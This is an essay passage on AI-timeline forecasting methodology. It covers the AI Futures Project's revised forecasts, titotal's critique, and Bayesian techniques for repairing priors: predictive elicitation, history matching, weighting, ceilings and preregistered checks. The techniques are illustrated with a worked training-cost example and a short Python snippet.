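### Two failures in opposite directions

A failed check takes away a reason to believe a forecast, but the event can still happen on the predicted date. The direction of one failure is also a poor guide to the direction of the next, as the AI Futures Project's revisions show. Its December 2025 model gave later dates than the old one, largely because it assumed smaller speedups from AI (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). The forecasts then moved earlier during 2026, with a sharp move in November.

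These are Kokotajlo's personal medians, which combine the models with other evidence. The first comes from *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, and the later ones come from the group's updates.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
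| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 |

The milestone in the last row is more demanding than an Automated Coder. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The revisions do not refute titotal, who had criticized the reasons for the forecast and offered no competing date. The title of the November update says that the intelligence explosion looks set to happen "in 2027 After All", but the revisions did not restore the reasons titotal had criticized. The largest single cause of the November revision was METR's report on Anthropic, which did not exist when titotal wrote.

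The programming error shows that a faulty model can match an estimate better than its corrected version does. The forecasters have not published the date on which their old model would have reached a 1.7-fold speedup, but it can be calculated from their formulas and Lifland's median inputs. If a superhuman coder is 60 months of progress away at the 2024 pace, the faulty code reaches an overall speed of 1.7 in about September 2026, and the corrected code in about October 2027. METR's estimate was for October 2026, so the faulty version was about a month early and the corrected version about a year late.

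A check can correctly reject a calculation whose answer later turns out to be right. The faulty formula matched METR's estimate by luck and still gave absurd results for the past, so the match doesn't justify keeping the error.

The revisions also don't show that *AI 2027* was right. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantities such as benchmark scores were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. But the speedup that Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report is five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario was therefore too fast on most of what people could measure in 2025, but it underestimated the speedup, which matters most for what comes next. Its forecasts for 2027 can't be checked yet.

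Frequent revisions alone are not a reason to trust forecasters less. Someone who updates properly can't know in advance which way their next revision will go. If they knew, they would already have made it. The AI Futures Project opened its April 2026 update by reminding readers that it had promised to move in both directions. In August, Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so a shift of a few years fits easily inside it. Planning around any one month's median would still be unwise.

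### Whether a flawed model is better than none

titotal has no objection to rough models as an intellectual exercise, but objects to people making life decisions based on them. Graphs, appendices and code can make a forecast look rigorous to a casual reader even if its main inputs are guesses. titotal declined to offer an alternative forecast, expecting that it would only encourage overconfidence, and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

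The forecasters reply that a model plus intuition beats intuition alone, and they base this partly on experience. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland sympathizes with people who prefer a direct guess to a model, but reports that the newer models seem far better than his earlier guesses. He also agrees with titotal about robust plans, but says "extreme uncertainty" is hard to act on without numbers, because it could describe views that lead to very different plans. One such view gives advanced AI an equal chance of arriving in each of the next 1,000 years, or 1% per decade. Another gives some weight to AI company executives, many of whom expect it soon.

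In some areas, there may be no plan that works well whether advanced AI arrives soon or late. A person who wants to influence AI policy might join a government immediately if advanced AI is three years away, but spend a decade building expertise if it is thirty years away. A compromise could work badly in both cases, and carrying on as before also relies on one of them being right.

The best argument for publishing a flawed model is that people can see when it fails. The forecasters say they simulate many futures partly to get predictions they can compare with evidence before advanced AI arrives. They made such a comparison in November 2026. Their program had given the speedup less than a 4% chance, so they could not tell themselves they had more or less expected it, as someone relying on intuition could have.

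Soon after the AI Futures Model came out, a reader asked titotal to review it. titotal was reluctant and mainly wanted to see some attempt to validate the model against actual data. titotal added that METR's exponential trend had held up for nearly a year, unlike the superexponential growth in *AI 2027*, so the forecasters needed to make a strong case for trusting the new model.

The request was reasonable, since the forecasters had used past data to help choose an input. Later data have gone partly against both sides. METR's original seven-month trend is now far too slow, though a faster exponential fits about as well as a superexponential curve. The new model badly underestimated the speedup from AI, whereas titotal's comment would suggest an overestimate.

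Whether a model is good enough to use also depends on the decision. Correcting the AI 2027 model cut Lifland's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The errors make no difference to someone who would change careers at anything above 20%, since both figures are above that threshold. Someone with a threshold of 40% would change careers based on the first figure but not the second, so they would have been right to want the model checked first.

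## Revising the inputs after a failed check

A forecaster who accepts that a check has failed can change anything from one line of code to the whole model. Small repairs should come first, because they leave most of the forecaster's beliefs alone and show more clearly what caused the failure. From smallest to largest, the main repairs are to:

1. correct a coding or unit error
2. narrow or reshape one prior
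3. link inputs that should move together
4. add a limit, such as a ceiling on spending
5. replace the equation

### What each repair costs

Correcting an error does not change any beliefs. Correcting one formula in the AI 2027 timelines model moved the median date by nine months, with no change to the inputs. Unit errors are just as easy to make. Growth of 0.40 a year means 2.5× if the units are log10 but only 1.5× if they are natural logarithms. Epoch AI warns users of GATE that the program's arithmetic can also produce absurd results.

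Changing one prior works well when a single input is far off. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* gives an example from a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI. Kokotajlo traced much of his disagreement with the forecast to its median estimate of the compute needed to run a transformative AI, which was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above what GPT-4 needs.

Narrowing a prior to remove absurd results is riskier because it can nearly rule out values that have already been observed. In the worked example on compute and spending, a training run in 2036 cost more than world output in 29.5% of draws. To cut that to 1% by narrowing the spending prior alone, the forecaster would have to reduce its standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.046. The 90% range for yearly growth would then be 2.1× to 3.0×, and growth of 3.5× or more, the rate Epoch AI measured for the 2020s, would have a probability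 of about 1 in 1,000. The median run in 2036 would still cost $10 trillion.

Correlating inputs can make a forecast wider or narrower. The AI Futures Model correlates the inputs for how quickly AI gets better at coding with those for how quickly it gets better at choosing research directions, so draws in which AI automates coding early also tend to have faster progress afterward. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that this was right, because if coding were automated late, vast amounts of computing power would be ready for use, which could make the later progress faster. Each correlation is therefore another judgment, and a model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs that could be correlated.

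Some links between inputs are exact rules, such as the one between the starting time horizon and the length of the first doubling in the AI 2027 model. A program can enforce such a rule by calculating one input from the other, which is safer than relying on users to remember it.

A forecaster can add a limit by keeping every draw and making spending level off as it approaches the limit, as Bio Anchors does at 1% of the largest economy's output. Discarding the draws that end up above the limit is easier but worse. With a constant growth rate and a ceiling at world output, it removes every draw in which spending grows faster than 3.2× a year, even from the forecast for 2027, although spending could grow 3.5× next year.

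Replacing the equation takes the most work because the old priors may no longer mean the same thing. Gelman and colleagues give the example of replacing a bell curve with a *t*-distribution, which has heavier tails. The input for the spread keeps its name and symbol, but with three degrees of freedom, the same value gives a standard deviation 1.7 times as large. A doubling time in calendar months can cause a similar problem. It already includes any help from AI, so a forecaster can't reuse it in an equation that adds this help separately.

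In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 timelines model and dropped the RE-Bench step. Lifland tried several alternatives to the formula for superexponential growth but found none that matched his intuitions better and was about as simple, so he kept the formula and changed the value of the formula's input.

### Asking experts about observables

With all of these repairs, the forecaster has to guess which change to an input will fix the output. Predictive elicitation avoids this guessing by asking experts what they expect to observe and working out the priors from their answers. Joseph Kadane and colleagues developed an early version for linear regression in 1980. Gelman and colleagues, citing a 2006 textbook by Anthony O'Hagan and colleagues, say that experts often find measurable quantities easier to judge than inputs nobody can observe.

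*Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev, 2025) explains how to find priors by running a prior predictive check in reverse. An expert gives a range for some observable. A program starts with trial priors, simulates the observable, measures how far the simulated range is from the expert's, and adjusts the priors to shrink the gap, repeating until the two ranges roughly agree. *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution* (Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues, 2020) proposes a general way to automate this search.

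For a simple AI model, a calculator is enough. Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion at the end of 2026, and an expert's 80% interval for the end of 2028 is $3 billion to $15 billion. The geometric mean is $6.7 billion, which means growth of 2.6× a year. The interval also determines the spread, but only after the forecaster decides how growth persists:

- one rate for both years: standard deviation of 0.14 in log10 units
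- a new rate each year: standard deviation of 0.19

Both priors reproduce the expert's answer exactly, so we can't tell from one question which is right. A question about total compute growth would narrow the possibilities even less, since many combinations of spending, price-performance and run length give the same total.

Asking the expert more questions helps, and the forecaster may also learn that no prior will work. Suppose the same expert gives $50 billion to $1 trillion for 2036. That implies growth of 1.7× a year over the decade, compared with 2.6× over the first two years. No constant growth rate fits both answers, because the expert expects growth to slow. The forecaster therefore needs to replace the equation. A question about "yearly spending growth" would probably not have revealed this.

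The method can't help with inputs that aren't tied to something familiar and observable. Nobody has watched a superhuman coder at work, so there is no easier question to replace "how long a task must a superhuman coder be able to do?"

### Whether experts do better this way

There is some evidence that people find observables easier to work with than model inputs, but little evidence that their forecasts improve. *PriorWeaver* (Xiao, Oulasvirta and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches with 17 people who knew some statistics but had never done a Bayesian analysis. Each set priors for two models, one predicting exam scores from study time and attendance, the other predicting gym members' weight from height and exercise. They drew the input distributions directly for one model, and for the other they built a small imaginary dataset on screen, which the program used to work out the priors.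 Both versions showed a prior predictive check after every attempt.

The check alone did not help people much. When setting inputs directly, most participants could see that the simulated results were wrong but struggled to find the right change. One kept getting exam scores above 100 and did not know how to remove them. Another found that small changes to an input caused large, unintended shifts. Ten of the 17 participants mostly guessed. The other seven first reasoned about exam scores or weights, then tried to convert their answers into inputs.

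With the imaginary datasets, people could add or remove cases to correct a specific fault. Their first priors already gave fairly sensible predictions, and they judged their final priors closer to what they believed. A few found the process tedious. The two versions asked different types of question, but the dataset version also had several linked charts, which may explain some of the benefit.

Xiao and colleagues measured whether priors matched people's beliefs, not whether those beliefs were accurate, which matters more for an AI forecast. They cite an earlier experiment by Goldstein and Rothschild in which people were more accurate when they drew a whole distribution than when they gave a few percentiles. AI forecasters usually give percentiles, so drawing the distribution might be an easy improvement.

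Better evidence will be slow to arrive. In *Prior knowledge elicitation*, Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) reviewed the field and concluded that practical tools were still a long way off. A realistic trial would need many experts, each spending weeks or months building a complex model in unfamiliar software. Mikkola and colleagues also found few convincing success stories, which makes such trials harder to fund.

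### Keeping the draws that match history

Another approach leaves the priors alone and selects among the draws. Peter Craig and colleagues developed history matching in the 1990s to compare computer models of oil reservoirs with records from the wells. For each draw, the tester calculates:

implausibility = |recorded value − simulated value| ÷ √(measurement variance + model-error variance)

The second variance is included because a simplified model will not match reality exactly, even with the best inputs. Testers usually discard draws with an implausibility above 3, then sample more densely among the remaining inputs and repeat. History matching identifies which inputs are still possible but does not estimate how probable each one is.

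Weighting does assign probabilities. A draw that matches the record well gets a large weight, and one that matches poorly gets a weight near zero. If the record has a bell-shaped error, then:

weight = exp(−½ × ((recorded value − simulated value) ÷ standard error)²)

A draw two standard errors from the record gets 14% of the weight of one that matches exactly. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives the same result.

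Experts often have beliefs about a model's outputs as well as its inputs, and the two can conflict. Bayesian melding, which David Poole and Adrian Raftery described in 2000 using a population model of bowhead whales, combines the output distribution that the inputs imply with the one the expert states directly, typically by taking their geometric mean. It then weights the sampled inputs using the combined distribution and any data.

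In the worked example, the inputs imply a median cost of $10 trillion for the largest run of 2036. If the expert directly estimates a range of $50 billion to $1 trillion, melding the two with equal weights gives a median of about $280 billion, and almost no draws exceed world output. But the constant-rate equation can reach $280 billion only if spending grows 1.8× a year from the start, about half the recent pace, so melding has distorted the growth input and hidden a fault in the equation.

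AI forecasters have used simpler versions of these methods. Cotra reduced the probability of compute requirements that developers had already passed, and the AI Futures Project discarded runs that did not match METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic. But discarding draws can leave very few, so if 4% of 1,000 draws match, the new forecast is based on only 40.

Whichever method the forecaster uses, they are now fitting the model to data. Those data can no longer serve as an independent check, because if the forecaster keeps only the draws that match a record, the model will match it.

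### What fitting does to the worked example

Together, the three inputs in the worked example implied compute growth of 0.58 a year in log10 units. Suppose the measured rate is 0.65 with a standard error of 0.05, or roughly 4× to 5× a year. All the distributions are bell curves, so the updated spending input follows from two lines:

- share of the gap assigned to spending = 0.20² ÷ (0.20² + 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.84
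- updated spending growth = 0.40 + 0.84 × (0.65 − 0.58) = 0.459

The standard deviation falls from 0.20 to 0.080. To get the same result by weighting, a reader can add these lines to the end of the earlier program:

```python
growth = spend + price + length
w = np.exp(-0.5 * ((growth - 0.65) / 0.05) ** 2)
over = 9 + years * spend > np.log10(120e12)
print("updated spending growth", np.average(spend, weights=w))
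print("above world output", np.average(over, weights=w))
```

The next table compares the model before and after the update, with one growth rate for all years.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median spending growth | 2.5× a year | 2.9× a year |
| Median cost in 2036 | $10 trillion | $39 trillion |
| 90% range for 2036 | $5 billion to $20 quadrillion | $1.9 trillion to $790 trillion |
| Draws above world output in 2036 | 29.5% | 27% |
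| Draws below $10,000 in 2016 | 31% | 30% |
| Draws above $10 million in 2016 | 16% | Less than 0.1% |

The forecast is much more precise, but it's almost as likely as before to be impossible because two effects nearly cancel out. The narrower spread alone would have cut the share of impossible draws to 9%, while the higher growth rate alone would have raised it to 40%. History matching does no better. With a cutoff of 3 and no allowance for model error, it keeps about half of the draws, and about 30% of those exceed world output.

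Only knowledge from outside the spending series, such as the size of the economy, can rule out the impossible draws. More accurate spending data would not be enough. Even if the forecaster knew for certain that spending had grown 3.5× a year, every draw would reach about $280 trillion if the model continued that rate for ten years. Recorded spending has always been far below world output, so there is no record of what happens as it gets close.

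The model therefore needs a ceiling, and the choice matters a great deal. These figures use the updated inputs and a world output of $120 trillion.

| Ceiling on one training run | Median draw reaches it | Draws that reach it by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of world output | Mid-2031 | More than 99% |
| 1% | Late 2033 | 97% |
| 10% | Late 2035 | 74% |
| 100% | Early 2038 | 27% |

With a ceiling of 1%, nearly every draw ends the decade at the ceiling, so the forecast for 2036 depends almost entirely on the forecaster's opinion about the ceiling. The ceiling needs its own prior and a published reason for that prior.

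The update also mainly adjusts the wrong input. It attributes 84% of the gap to spending because spending had the widest prior, and it raises the estimated growth in run length only from 1.12× to 1.13× a year, far below the measured 1.4×. A forecaster needs data on run length to correct that estimate.

The updated inputs are no longer independent. To match the record, a draw with fast spending growth must have slow growth in the other inputs, so spending now has a correlation of −0.54 with each of the other two. Drawing each input independently from its new range would widen the spread of compute growth from 0.049 to 0.105, so it is safer to save the weighted draws than just the ranges.

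Fazio, Scholz and Bürkner (2024) use correlations between inputs in *Generative Bayesian Modeling with Implicit Priors*. In one of their models, reasonable-looking independent priors gave predictions that were wrong by up to five orders of magnitude. Updating the priors on five observations cut the error to two orders of magnitude and linked the inputs in ways that would have been hard to specify by hand. They wanted stable simulations for testing statistical software, but using so little data also helps forecasters because it leaves the rest available for a check.

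The update changes the forecast only because the model uses the same growth rate for past and future years. If the model draws a new rate every year from a fixed prior, past growth provides no information about later years, and the share of impossible draws stays at 4.4%.

### Tuning until the picture looks right

A forecaster who keeps revising the inputs will eventually find a version that passes the check. If each revised version has a 20% chance of passing by luck and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five passes is 67%. Readers who see only the fifth version can't tell that four others came before it.

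Even an honest forecaster may look for errors only when a result seems wrong. In 2020, Gelman and colleagues were running an election model for *The Economist* that gave Joe Biden a 99% chance of winning the national vote. That seemed too high, so they rechecked the model. They found bugs and also raised the correlations between states, which made the national result more uncertain. The revised probability was 98%. They acknowledge that they might never have looked if the original number hadn't seemed suspicious. Bugs that produce a believable answer tend to go unnoticed, so a forecaster should search just as hard when a model passes the check.

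The best protection is to choose the observables and thresholds before running the program. For checks against expert knowledge, Bürkner and colleagues recommend picking a summary that people can interpret, deciding which values are plausible, and only then simulating. In the worked example, a forecaster could write down in advance that the model fails if more than 1% of draws exceed a tenth of world output in 2036, or if more than 5% put the largest run of 2016 below $10,000. The AI Futures Project similarly collected estimates of past research speedups before looking at its corrected backcast.

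Holding back some of the data also helps the forecaster test the revision. In the worked example, the update used compute growth and held back the cost of training in 2016. Checking against that cost showed that the update had removed the absurdly expensive runs but left almost all of the absurdly cheap ones. AI series are short and often share data, so the forecaster should hold back a different kind of measurement, such as electricity use, rather than a few points from the same curve.

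Forecasters should also publish the first version that failed, along with the size of each change. The AI Futures Project has done much of this. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* reports how far the bug fix moved the forecast, and the revised graph on the *AI 2027* website keeps the faulty curve next to simulated runs from the model. The group had expected mistakes and advertised payments for critics. It paid both titotal and Peter Johnson, who received $500.

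Gelman and colleagues argue that a model that has been revised and then survived severe tests is often more trustworthy than a preregistered one that nobody has tested. That seems right for AI forecasts, provided that at least one of the tests comes after the last revision and uses data that was not used in that revision. Some people would instead prefer forecasters to fix their model in advance and never revise it.
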